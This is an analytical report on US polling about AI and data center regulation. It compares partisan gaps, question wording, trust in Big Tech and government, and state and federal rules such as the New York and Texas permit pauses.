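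The four-point gap in Navigator's December poll is unusually small. If it were accurate and comparable with the others, the parties would have moved 22 points closer between Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll and December, then 25 points apart again by Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. A difference in wording or sampling is a far more likely explanation. Navigator described regulation as a way to limit AI's possible harm to society, and did not ask people to judge the government. It also interviewed registered voters from an online panel that people volunteer to join, whereas the Annenberg center used a probability panel and Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers.

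Changes between two polls by the same pollster are better evidence of real movement. Between Navigator's two polls, the share of Democrats who wanted more regulation rose by 11 points, which is probably more than chance would produce if each poll included about 400 Democrats. The share of Republicans rose by two points. The gap between the parties therefore grew by nine points, but the margin of error on that change would be at least ±9 points, so it is only weak evidence that they are moving apart. In the Quinnipiac polls, the largest change was among independents, whose share rose by 13 points in 11 months. That change also looks real, because the margin of error would be about ±8 points with 400 independents in each poll. The Pennsylvania surveys show no clear change in either party.

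The USC figures are higher than those in the summer Pennsylvania survey for all three groups, by six points for Democrats, 10 for Republicans and 11 for independents. The differences for Democrats and Republicans are larger than chance would normally produce. Opinion may have shifted during the campaign, when candidates of both parties were attacking data centers, or the two panels may differ. The gap between the parties is similar in both surveys.

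Opinions on data centers are harder to compare because the other pollsters asked mostly about building them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans between spring and summer. The Republican majority is recent. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that Republicans were 15 points more likely to say they would support a local data center than oppose one. By August, Issues & Insights (2026) reported that 53% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats put limiting the impact of data centers ahead of maintaining American leadership in AI.

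### How pollsters sort independents

Many people who call themselves independents lean toward one party. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 28% of adults called themselves Republicans, 27% Democrats, 30% independents and 15% something else. When Pew asked the last two groups which party they leaned toward, most chose one, leaving only about 5% of all adults outside both parties. The term "independents" can therefore cover about 45% of adults if it includes people who lean toward a party, or about 5% if it doesn't.

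The Annenberg Public Policy Center counts people who lean toward a party with that party, according to its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. This leaves a small group of independents whose results are unstable. In May, the center reported that 72% of independents had said "too little" in the spring survey, based on 115 people. In August, it republished the same survey with 162 people in the group, including some who had not named a party, and the figure fell to 61%. Comparing the original 72% with the summer's 61% would show a large drop among independents that comes entirely from the change in who was counted.

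Quinnipiac normally asks people whether they consider themselves a Republican, a Democrat, an independent "or what" (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). If it counts leaners, the independents who lean toward a party, as independents, that group is large and the party groups contain only people who readily identify with a party. Such people may disagree more sharply than leaners do, which could help explain why Quinnipiac's gaps are the widest in the table.

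Agsten and Bruine de Bruin do not explain how they sorted people into the three groups. USC probably counted at least some independents who lean toward a party as members of that party, unless its sample had too many Democrats. The national figure is an average of the three groups, weighted by size, and it can reach 78% for data centers only if Democrats make up about a third or more of the weighted sample. That is more than the 27% of adults who call themselves Democrats in Pew's data, but less than the 49% who either do so or lean Democratic.

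### Which party holds the White House

People tend to judge the government more kindly when their own party runs it. This could affect answers to the USC question, because saying that the government does too little criticizes the people in office, and in October 2026 the president was a Republican, Donald Trump.

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), shows that Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In August 2024, under Joe Biden, a Democrat, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats.

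Democrats do not seem to have lost faith in regulators generally. In March 2025, 36% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but 54% trusted the European Union, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% the European Union. CBS News also found that Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, while Republicans were divided.

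Having confidence in the government is different from wanting more regulation. A Republican who distrusted Biden's government may have wanted it to leave AI alone. The change of president also cannot fully explain Pew's results, because the parties' views of companies diverged too. In 2024, about six in ten people in each party lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

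Questions that do not ask people to judge the government give better evidence of how far the parties agree. When Fox News asked voters in May 2026 about priorities for AI, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public interest, a gap of six points. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. These gaps, like Navigator's, are smaller than the 18 to 29 points on questions about whether the government is doing enough.

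Republicans were already less keen than Democrats on regulation before Trump returned to office. In *Regulate AI?*, Kasperowicz reported a Fox News poll from Biden's presidency in which 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans called it very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI. If the gap depended only on the president's party, Republicans should have been at least as keen as Democrats then. The evidence fits a lasting difference of perhaps 10 points over policy, with opinions of the current government explaining the rest of the gap. A firmer estimate would require asking the same "too little" question under presidents of both parties.

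### General views of regulation

Republicans' preference for smaller government could create a lasting difference between the parties. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to favor a reduced government role in data centers.

Yet few Republicans think the government has done too much to regulate AI. In the summer Pennsylvania survey, 9% of Republicans said so, as did 8% of Democrats. The main difference was that 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats said it had done "about the right amount". Those Republicans may be satisfied with Trump's policy, or they may dislike regulation and think there is little of it, so the result doesn't rule out a difference in principle between the parties.

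Some Republicans may not have made up their minds. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 18% of Republicans gave no opinion on whether the government was doing enough, compared with 6% of Democrats. Among people who gave an opinion, 72% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats said it was not doing enough, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 22. Very few people in either party were undecided in the Pennsylvania survey, which offered "about the right amount" as a middle option.

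### Different worries about AI

Democrats are also more worried about AI than Republicans, but this difference is fairly new. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Two months earlier, Quinnipiac had found a 26-point gap between the parties on whether the government was doing enough. If the parties were equally worried at the time, general worry about AI is very unlikely to have caused that gap.

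Democrats and Republicans have since moved apart on some measures. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. That question did not ask about the government, so the parties must disagree to some extent about AI itself. Still, party loyalty may influence this answer too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

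The spring Pennsylvania survey allows a rough estimate of how much worry about AI's impact contributes to the gap between the parties. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% said the government had done too little. The share was 79% among those who expected a somewhat negative impact, 57% among those who expected equal good and harm, 47% among those who expected a somewhat positive impact and 43% among those who expected a very positive one. If members of both parties had answered at these rates, and the parties differed only in how many people held each expectation, about 68% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans would have said "too little". Different expectations would then account for about five of the 24 points between the parties. Other worries, such as the speed of development, might account for more.

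The parties also worry about different things. In the summer Pennsylvania survey, they differed most over the environment, which 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm. The figures were 66% and 50% for jobs, and 74% and 65% for privacy. Labow found a similar pattern in what people want from the government. Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but differed more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

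Ipsos also identifies the environment as a main point of difference over data centers. However, *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC at the University of Chicago, found a 13-point party gap for AI, the smallest for any industry in its poll. If environmental worries were the main reason for the gap in the USC survey, the parties should also be further apart on data centers, which use a lot of water and electricity, than on AI, but the gap is only one point wider.

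## Whom do Americans distrust over data centers?

In the USC survey, 71% of Americans had no trust "at all" in big tech companies to serve the interests of society when developing data centers, and 59% had none in the national government.

The 12-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is at most ±3.9 points with a design effect of 1.68. The two figures also imply that at least 30% of Americans distrust both institutions, and that at least 12% distrust Big Tech but not the government.

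### What "at all" may mean

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin do not list the answer choices. They use "at all" only for the tech companies, though the 59% probably refers to the same answer. They report on only two institutions, so it is unclear whether USC asked about others, such as state governments or electric utilities.

The missing scale matters because 71% is very high for the most negative answer. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens in February and March. Only 21% said they trusted technology companies "not at all" to use technology responsibly, and another 25% said "not much". When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in May how often they trusted the federal government to do the right thing, 31% said "rarely or never" and 43% said "only some of the time".

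USC may have offered fewer negative answers. On a scale of "a lot", "some" and "not at all", for example, a person with only a little trust might choose "not at all". USC may also have combined two negative answers, in which case "at all" is too strong. But the scale probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since YouGov's two negative answers add up to only 46%. "Big tech companies" probably sounds worse than "technology companies", and data centers had become unpopular by October.

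Agsten and Bruine de Bruin write that "even most Republicans and daily AI users" do not trust big tech companies, although both groups are slightly less negative than other Americans about Big Tech and the national government. They give no percentages for either group, but their description narrows the range. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and only 51% of them distrusted Big Tech, about 80% of everyone else would have to distrust it, and a gap of about 29 points is too large to call slight. With a ten-point gap, 64% of Republicans would distrust Big Tech.

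The small difference over the government is more surprising, because Republicans usually trust a Republican administration far more than Democrats do. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, 7% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats had very little confidence in the presidency. The parties were closer on Congress, at 35% and 59%. Some Republicans in the USC survey may have been thinking of Congress when they judged "the national government", or may have disagreed with Trump's support for the industry.

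### Is distrust a "key predictor" of wanting regulation?

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of Big Tech "one key predictor of wanting regulation". The only evidence they give is the 71% figure, which cannot support the claim because it does not show whether people who distrust Big Tech also want more regulation.

A cross-tabulation would show this. It splits respondents by their answer to the trust question and gives the share of each group who want more regulation. The table below has four invented examples, each of which matches the published results of 71% distrusting Big Tech and 78% wanting more regulation of data centers.

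| Invented example | Want more regulation, among the 71% who distrust Big Tech | Want more regulation, among the other 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest possible link | 100% | 24% |
| Moderate link | 85% | 61% |
| No link | 78% | 78% |
| Strongest possible reverse link | 69% | 100% |

The last example is far-fetched, but the published figures do not rule it out.

To call distrust a key predictor, the authors would also need to compare it with other predictors, such as party. Researchers usually do this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. For a yes-or-no answer, a common form is:

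log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b₁ × distrust + b₂ × party + b₃ × age + …

- p is the chance that a person says the government does too little.
- distrust is 1 for someone who distrusts Big Tech and 0 for anyone else.
- b₁ measures how strongly distrust goes with wanting regulation, among people of the same party, age and so on. If it is zero, distrust adds nothing to the prediction.
- a is a constant that sets the starting level.

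"Predictor" is a technical term from this kind of analysis, and Bruine de Bruin is an experienced survey researcher, so the short article may well be based on a regression that it doesn't report. The claim is plausible, since people who distrust an industry would probably be keener than others to regulate it.

Comparisons between groups only partly support the claim. Republicans and daily AI users are less distrustful of Big Tech than other people and also less likely to want regulation, which fits the claim. But distrust cannot explain much of the gap between the parties. If Republicans were ten points less likely than Democrats to distrust Big Tech, and the moderate link in the table were correct, distrust would account for about 2.4 points of the 19-point gap between the parties on regulating data centers.

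In Gallup's June poll, 56% of people aged 18 to 34 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of people aged 55 and over. If distrust were the main reason for wanting regulation, young people should want it considerably more often than older people, but in the USC survey they wanted it slightly less often.

Even a strong correlation would not show that distrust causes the demand for regulation. A resident whose electric bill has gone up might blame a nearby data center, and so distrust its owner and want stricter rules. Someone who already favors regulation might come to distrust companies because they lobby against it. Some respondents may also pick the most negative answer to every question, which alone would create a correlation.

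An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents about a company that broke a promise to a town, then ask everyone about trust in companies and about regulation. If those who heard the story trusted companies less and wanted more regulation, distrust would be a likely cause, although the story might also have made people want rules directly. USC could also interview the same panel members again to see whether people who lose trust in Big Tech later want more regulation.

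### The comparison with Gallup's industry ratings

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin imply that Americans trust Big Tech even less than they trust the national government on data centers. To show how remarkable this is, they note that the government was the least trusted of 25 sectors in Gallup's 2025 ratings, below even the pharmaceutical industry.

The government did come last in Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, with about six in ten adults viewing it negatively. Idaho Farm Bureau's *Farming again leads national Gallup poll* gives its positive rating as 23%. Gallup asked whether people viewed each sector positively or negatively, not whether they trusted it. The article also leaves out that the computer industry, the closest on Gallup's list to Big Tech, came second with a positive rating of 59%.

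"The computer industry" is a poor match for Big Tech because it may make people think of laptops. In 2024, Gallup listed "internet industry" separately, and 36% viewed it positively, compared with 52% for the computer industry. Companies such as Google and Amazon could belong to either.

People may also rank institutions differently in general than on a single issue because they are judging different things. Someone who finds Amazon convenient may still doubt that it will look after a town's water supply. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that in December 2025, 78% had a favorable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon, but only 27% trusted tech companies a lot or some to develop AI "to do the right thing". The people who profit from data centers are also different from those who live near them. Participants in *What's in It for Me*, a study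 of attitudes to data centers by the think tank Third Way, believed that the construction would benefit others but not them.

The Bentley-Gallup survey is a closer comparison, because its question about how much people trust various groups "to act in the best interest of society" has almost the same wording as the USC question, but without a specific issue. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults in May, and 41% trusted businesses. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 74% did not trust the federal government, up from 69% a year earlier. Americans therefore trust business more than the government in general, but they trust Big Tech less than the government on data centers.

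Part of this reversal comes from the word "businesses", which includes small ones. In Gallup's June poll, 67% of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, compared with 20% for large technology companies and 17% for big business. The 20% was the lowest figure for technology companies since Gallup began asking about them in 2020, when it was 32%.

### Why other surveys disagree about tech companies

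Three surveys from 2025 and early 2026 seem to have very different results about tech companies, but much of the difference comes from the questions. Advocacy groups published or sponsored all three surveys.

According to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), Big Tech was the least trusted of 11 institutions to protect communities from the negative effects of data centers. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, worked with Climate Power and another climate group, America Is All In, and surveyed 5,428 people online between January 30 and February 3. Respondents saw random pairs of institutions and picked the one they trusted more, and Big Tech won 26% of its pairings. The firm's report also tests campaign messages for Democratic governors.

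The 26% is the share of pairings Big Tech won, not the share of Americans who trust it. Every pairing has a winner, so the average institution wins about half the time, whether people trust all of them or none. The result shows that Big Tech ranks low, which agrees with the USC survey, but not how many people distrust it.

Big Tech's share was nearly the same among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 (26%) and people who voted for Trump (27%). Harris voters preferred it to the Trump administration (14%) and Republicans in Congress (17%), while Trump voters preferred it to Democrats in Congress (18%) and Democrats in their state (19%). Big Tech still came last overall because both groups ranked it low, while each party's politicians got higher shares from their own voters.

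*National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a November survey of 2,257 likely voters by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. Asked whether they trusted the companies developing AI to "adequately prioritize safety", 70% said they distrusted them and 12% trusted them. The only answers offered were "trust", "distrust" and "not sure", so people with mild doubts had no middle answer. Distrust was higher among Democrats (78%) than Republicans (58%).

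Tech companies did much better in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews in August and September. Half of respondents trusted the companies developing AI to ensure that it had proper guardrails. In the detailed results, 42% trusted federal agencies and 35% trusted elected officials in Washington. Fathom's summary describes the 35% as trust in the federal government, which makes the companies' lead over federal agencies look like 15 points instead of eight. Independent experts did best, at 56%. This result suits Fathom, which promotes independent organizations that would check AI systems.

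The table gives the share of respondents who distrusted each institution. It combines all negative answers, including "very little" and "none" in Gallup's poll. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Survey | What people judged | Tech companies | National government |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC survey, October 2026 | Acting in society's interest on data centers | 71% | 59% |
| Gallup, June 2026 | General confidence | 41% | Congress 54%, presidency 55% |
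| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Using technology responsibly | 46% | – |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Giving safety enough priority in AI | 70% | – |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Ensuring guardrails for AI | 42% | Agencies 49%, elected officials 54% |

Distrust of tech companies is highest in the two surveys that pointed to a possible conflict between a company's interests and the public's. Fathom's question was partly about competence, and companies that build AI at least understand it. One Democratic voter in its focus groups said legislators "aren't AI experts". The answer scales probably also matter, because 30% of Fathom's respondents trusted companies only "some", and a few of them might have chosen "distrust" if they had to choose between trust and distrust.

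Blue Rose also counted "a lot" and "some" as trust, yet its figure for tech companies on AI was 27%, little more than half of Fathom's. The two questions differ, but the gap is wide enough that the samples may differ too. The USC and Blue Rose results are more relevant to data centers, and both show less trust in Big Tech than in the government.

### Why people want regulation from a government they distrust

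At least 37% of Americans both distrust the national government over data centers and say the government does too little to regulate them. This is the smallest possible overlap between the 59% and the 78%. The two views seem to conflict, since a person who distrusts officials might not want to give them more power.

One explanation is that people prefer regulation to letting the companies decide, since more people distrust the companies than the government. In the Blue Rose research, 69% agreed that a few private tech companies should not be the only ones to decide how AI is developed and used. This can explain the answers of people who trust the government slightly more than Big Tech, but not those of people who think both are equally bad.

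Many people may also have had different parts of government in mind when they answered the two questions. The trust question was about the national government, while the regulation question, as reported, was about "the government", which could include states and towns. America Is All In (2026) found in July that 21% trusted their state government most on data centers, 18% the federal government and 10% their local government. People also distinguish between parts of the federal government. In the Blue Rose pairings, agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won 72% of the time, more than any other institution, while the Trump administration won 44%. Even among Trump voters, the agencies won 69%. So a person could distrust the administration and still want the EPA to set limits on data centers.

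Weak regulation may even cause distrust. People who think officials have let tech companies do as they please have reason both to distrust the government and to say it does too little. Some evidence supports this view. In the Blue Rose research, 55% believed that Trump and Republicans do not hold big tech and utility companies accountable for using huge amounts of energy and raising electricity rates. In the Demand Progress survey, 78% said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

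Rules can also take the place of trust. If a law requires a company to pay for the power lines it needs, residents can complain or sue when it doesn't, so they depend less on anyone's good intentions. Few people trust promises alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Americans Are Skeptical Big Tech Will Cover All Data Center Costs* (2026) reports a Consumer Reports survey in which 75% of adults lacked confidence that developers would keep their promise to cover their data centers' energy costs.

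Tuccille (2025), a columnist for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, considers this pattern perverse and says there is evidence that low trust leads to bigger government. The objection has some force, because a government that companies can influence may write rules that suit them. But people can want AI regulated without wanting bigger government in general. Among Republicans in the Demand Progress survey, 61% worried more that the government would regulate business too much than too little, and 62% worried that it would not regulate AI enough, so at least 23% held both views.

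Finally, some respondents may never have considered the two questions together. USC could find out how common this is by asking people who distrust the government which agency or level of government should regulate data centers and whether they would still want more regulation if the current administration wrote the rules.

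## Which rules already existed, and which further ones do people support?

In October 2026, the United States had no general federal law on AI, only a few narrow federal rules and a growing number of state laws. Data centers already needed local and state approvals, and New York and Texas had stopped granting some of them. In polls, Democrats and Republicans agree more closely on particular rules for AI than on whether the government does too little. They still differ over how far the government should interfere with data centers, and many people who want stricter rules for data centers don't want construction to stop.

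### Rules on AI

Most federal rules that affect AI are older laws that apply to everyone. For example, a bank may not discriminate against borrowers, whether an employee or a computer program makes the decision. Congress has also addressed a few specific harms. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

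President Trump has mostly avoided placing new duties on AI developers. In January 2025, he revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models for a federal security review, which the Star-Telegram describes as voluntary.

States have gone further, and Trump has tried to stop them. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband internet. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress had already declined to block state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year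 ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. Trump's order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most state rules on data centers.

Several state laws took effect on January 1, 2026:

- California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Another California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.
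- Texas bans AI systems that someone has designed to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.
- Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on large AI developers in December 2025, but it takes effect only in 2027.

These laws do not seem to have satisfied the people who live under them. The West had the highest share of "too little" answers on AI in the USC survey, even though about half its population lives in California, which has some of the country's strictest AI laws. However, some Californians may have been judging the federal government rather than their own state.

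### Who decides on data centers

No single authority approves a data center. Cities and counties usually use zoning, which sets the permitted uses of land, to decide whether a developer may build on a site. Texas counties are an exception because they have almost no zoning powers. *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits* (Lee, 2026) reports that rural Texas voters and lawmakers became alarmed after developers began choosing unincorporated land far from the cities.

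A data center may need permits from state environmental agencies for air pollution from its diesel generators or its own gas power plant, and for stormwater runoff during construction. State utility regulators approve the electricity rates that data centers pay and decide how to divide the cost of new power lines between data centers and other customers.

Federal agencies set national standards for air and water pollution and regulate electricity sales between states, but they rarely choose where a data center goes. The Trump administration has used its powers mainly to help the industry. In June 2026, Volcovici and Lange reported for Reuters that the administration had directed agencies to speed up permits for AI infrastructure.

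Some local governments have used their zoning powers to pause data center construction. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and Madison, Wisconsin, did the same in January 2026. A moratorium gives officials time to write rules for an industry that their zoning codes may not mention.

### The New York pause

New York was the first state to pause data center permits statewide. On June 4, 2026, its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centers, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Hochul decided to act on her own instead, Hughes reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026).

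Her Executive Order 62, signed on July 14, pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. A data center running constantly at 50 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 40,000 average American homes. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026) reports that large data centers had asked to connect almost 12 gigawatts to the state's grid by May, or 240 times that threshold.

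Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but it may last longer, because the order has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). It runs until a state agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on electricity, water, air quality and nearby communities. Hochul was still promoting the pause during the month of the USC survey, and discussed it with two members of Congress at a farm on October 6, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026).

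### The Texas pause

Texas already had some rules for data centers. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, covers customers that use 75 megawatts or more. These customers must disclose information about their projects and reduce their electricity use in certain circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

Governor Abbott then tightened the rules in stages during his campaign for reelection, as Cobler (2026) describes in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. In June 2026, Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure that serves them. The regulator's chair replied on July 17 with a list of steps already under way and asked the legislature for more authority over the industry.

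On August 3, Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the main grid until the regulator and ERCOT had audited all projects seeking a connection. He warned in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) that projects that did not comply would get no connection. The order could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

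On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state water board finished their audits. Developers have to report their electricity and water use, owners, tax breaks and effects on local communities. ERCOT expected that its part could take until December, according to Lee.

Critics doubted that the agency was obeying Abbott's order. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found more than a dozen data center plans still moving through the permit process in October. The group said that after the order, the agency had approved at least six stormwater permits, which developers need before clearing land on large sites. On October 20, the agency said it had suspended those permits. It had also told Abbott that it was pausing permits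 for work "directly supporting data centers", which is narrower than his order to stop "all permits related to data center projects".

Some people who told USC in October that the government did too little lived in states that had already halted many approvals. Some of them may have wanted permanent rules, because both pauses were temporary and a governor could lift either one. Others may not have heard of the pauses.

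### Support for particular AI rules

*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, measured support for seven AI measures in a national sample of 2,509 adults in February 2026. Large majorities of both parties favored all seven. The table paraphrases their wording.

| Measure | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a federal agency to monitor AI programs and enforce regulation | 80% | 85% | 79% |
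| Make new AI programs pass a government test before they make critical decisions, such as on loans or hiring | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Let the government audit programs that already make such decisions | 74% | 77% | 73% |
| Require a label on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Negotiate a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs | 77% | 82% | 78% |
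| Negotiate a treaty to ban AI weapons that fire without a direct human command | 79% | 82% | 81% |

The largest gap between the parties is six points, compared with 18 in the USC survey. The project also surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts with competitive elections, between May 27 and June 25. In every one of these states and districts, at least 59% of each party favored each measure. The figures for single districts are rough. If a district's sample included 150 Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be about nine points.

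The near-unanimity comes partly from how the project chose its questions. It picked measures that had won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the results can show that people agree on particular rules, but not how common such agreement is. The respondents also came from online panels that people volunteer to join. The descriptions of the measures included benefits, such as preventing "unintended biases", but no drawbacks, although the earlier surveys did include arguments against each proposal.

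Republicans' support for a new agency is the most surprising result, given their usual preference for smaller government. Only 53% of Republicans in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If both surveys are accurate, at least a quarter of Republicans favored the agency without thinking the government had done too little. Some of them may have agreed because the proposal sounded reasonable, as people often do in surveys. Others may have been content with Trump's policy so far but seen a need for an agency in the future.

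The parties are further apart on checking the most advanced models before release, with a 12-point gap in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, about a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, and asked about a "formal review process" instead. Majorities of both parties supported it, as did 63% of independents. The parties therefore still agree on regulating AI when pollsters name specific rules, though few pollsters have also mentioned what people would have to give up for them.

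### Rules or a halt for data centers?

Support for a moratorium on data centers depends on the alternatives offered. In a June poll, 49% of respondents supported a moratorium on new construction, 16% opposed it, 27% were neutral and 8% did not know, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In July, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters to choose between a moratorium and clear rules that would still allow "responsible data centers" to be built. The rules were chosen by 57% and the moratorium by 23%, while 9% wanted neither and 12% were not sure.

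ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports the July results. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that favors regulating AI, and the poll's wording helped the rules beat a moratorium. The rules option included transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher electric bills, while the moratorium option listed no benefits. Still, the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference from the June poll. Many people who support a moratorium when pollsters offer no alternative may see it as a way to get better terms.

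Another question in the July poll supports this interpretation. It described a data center that would have to disclose its electricity use, pay for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. On those terms, 58% of voters would let the project go ahead, 24% would stop it and 18% were not sure. So about a quarter of voters seem to oppose data centers under almost any rules.

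Navigator's polls fit the same pattern. In September 2026, Boudreau reported that most Americans wanted to slow or halt data center construction. That majority includes both people who could accept a slower pace and people who want no more data centers. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues tested two replies to the argument that the country must build data centers to compete with China. A reply that favored building them while protecting consumers and the environment, and making tech companies "pay their fair share", had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for a reply that favored slowing or stopping construction. Opinion of data centers has worsened since then, so the gap may be narrower now.

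In the July poll, 78% supported making data center companies pay for the grid upgrades they need, and 13% opposed it. Four in five wanted communities' deals with data centers, including tax breaks, to be public, and 74% wanted large data centers to disclose how much electricity they use. These rules would cost most voters little. ARI did not publish separate results for Democrats and Republicans, so we can't tell from this poll whether the parties agree.

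Ipsos (2026) published results by party from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults from a probability panel, conducted June 3–8. Respondents rated how well several statements described their own views, including one that federal, state and local governments "should not interfere" with private businesses building data centers.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
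| Extremely or very well | 12% | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| Somewhat well | 27% | 21% | 35% | 24% |
| Not too well or not at all well | 57% | 69% | 47% | 57% |

Ipsos counts the first two rows as agreement, which gives 29% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans after rounding. The 22-point gap shows a real difference over the government's role, but most Republicans who agreed chose only "somewhat well". The margin of error for Republicans is 2.6 points, so it is unclear whether a majority of them agreed.

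The Republican results also seem to conflict with the USC survey, in which 69% of Republicans said the government did too little to regulate data centers. If opinions had not changed between June and October, at least 20% of Republicans held both views. Some may have changed their minds as the campaign turned against data centers. Others may take "interfering" to mean blocking a project and "regulating" to mean making its owner pay for power lines.

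People also disagree about which government should make the rules. Napolitan News Service's *25% Want Feds Deciding Regulations on Data Centers* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 registered voters on who should decide on regulations and licensing for data centers. State governments were chosen by 37%, local governments by 30% and the federal government by 25%. For AI, 52% in the spring Pennsylvania survey wanted the federal government to lead. That question offered only the federal government and the states, so the two results are not fully comparable. But a voter could reasonably want national rules for a chatbot that works the same everywhere and local control over a data center that uses the town's water.

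### Proposals since the election

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on November 3. Most of the federal data center bills they may now pursue date from before the election. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, describes several of them:

- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of new AI data centers.
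- The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause.
- The GRID Act, which has supporters in both parties, would bar new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid.

Senate Democrats had blocked a weaker bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would only have required states to consider standards for dividing electricity costs. The GRID Savings Act is the closest of these proposals to what most voters supported in the July poll. None had become law when Edwards wrote on November 12. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and Trump could veto any bill it passes.

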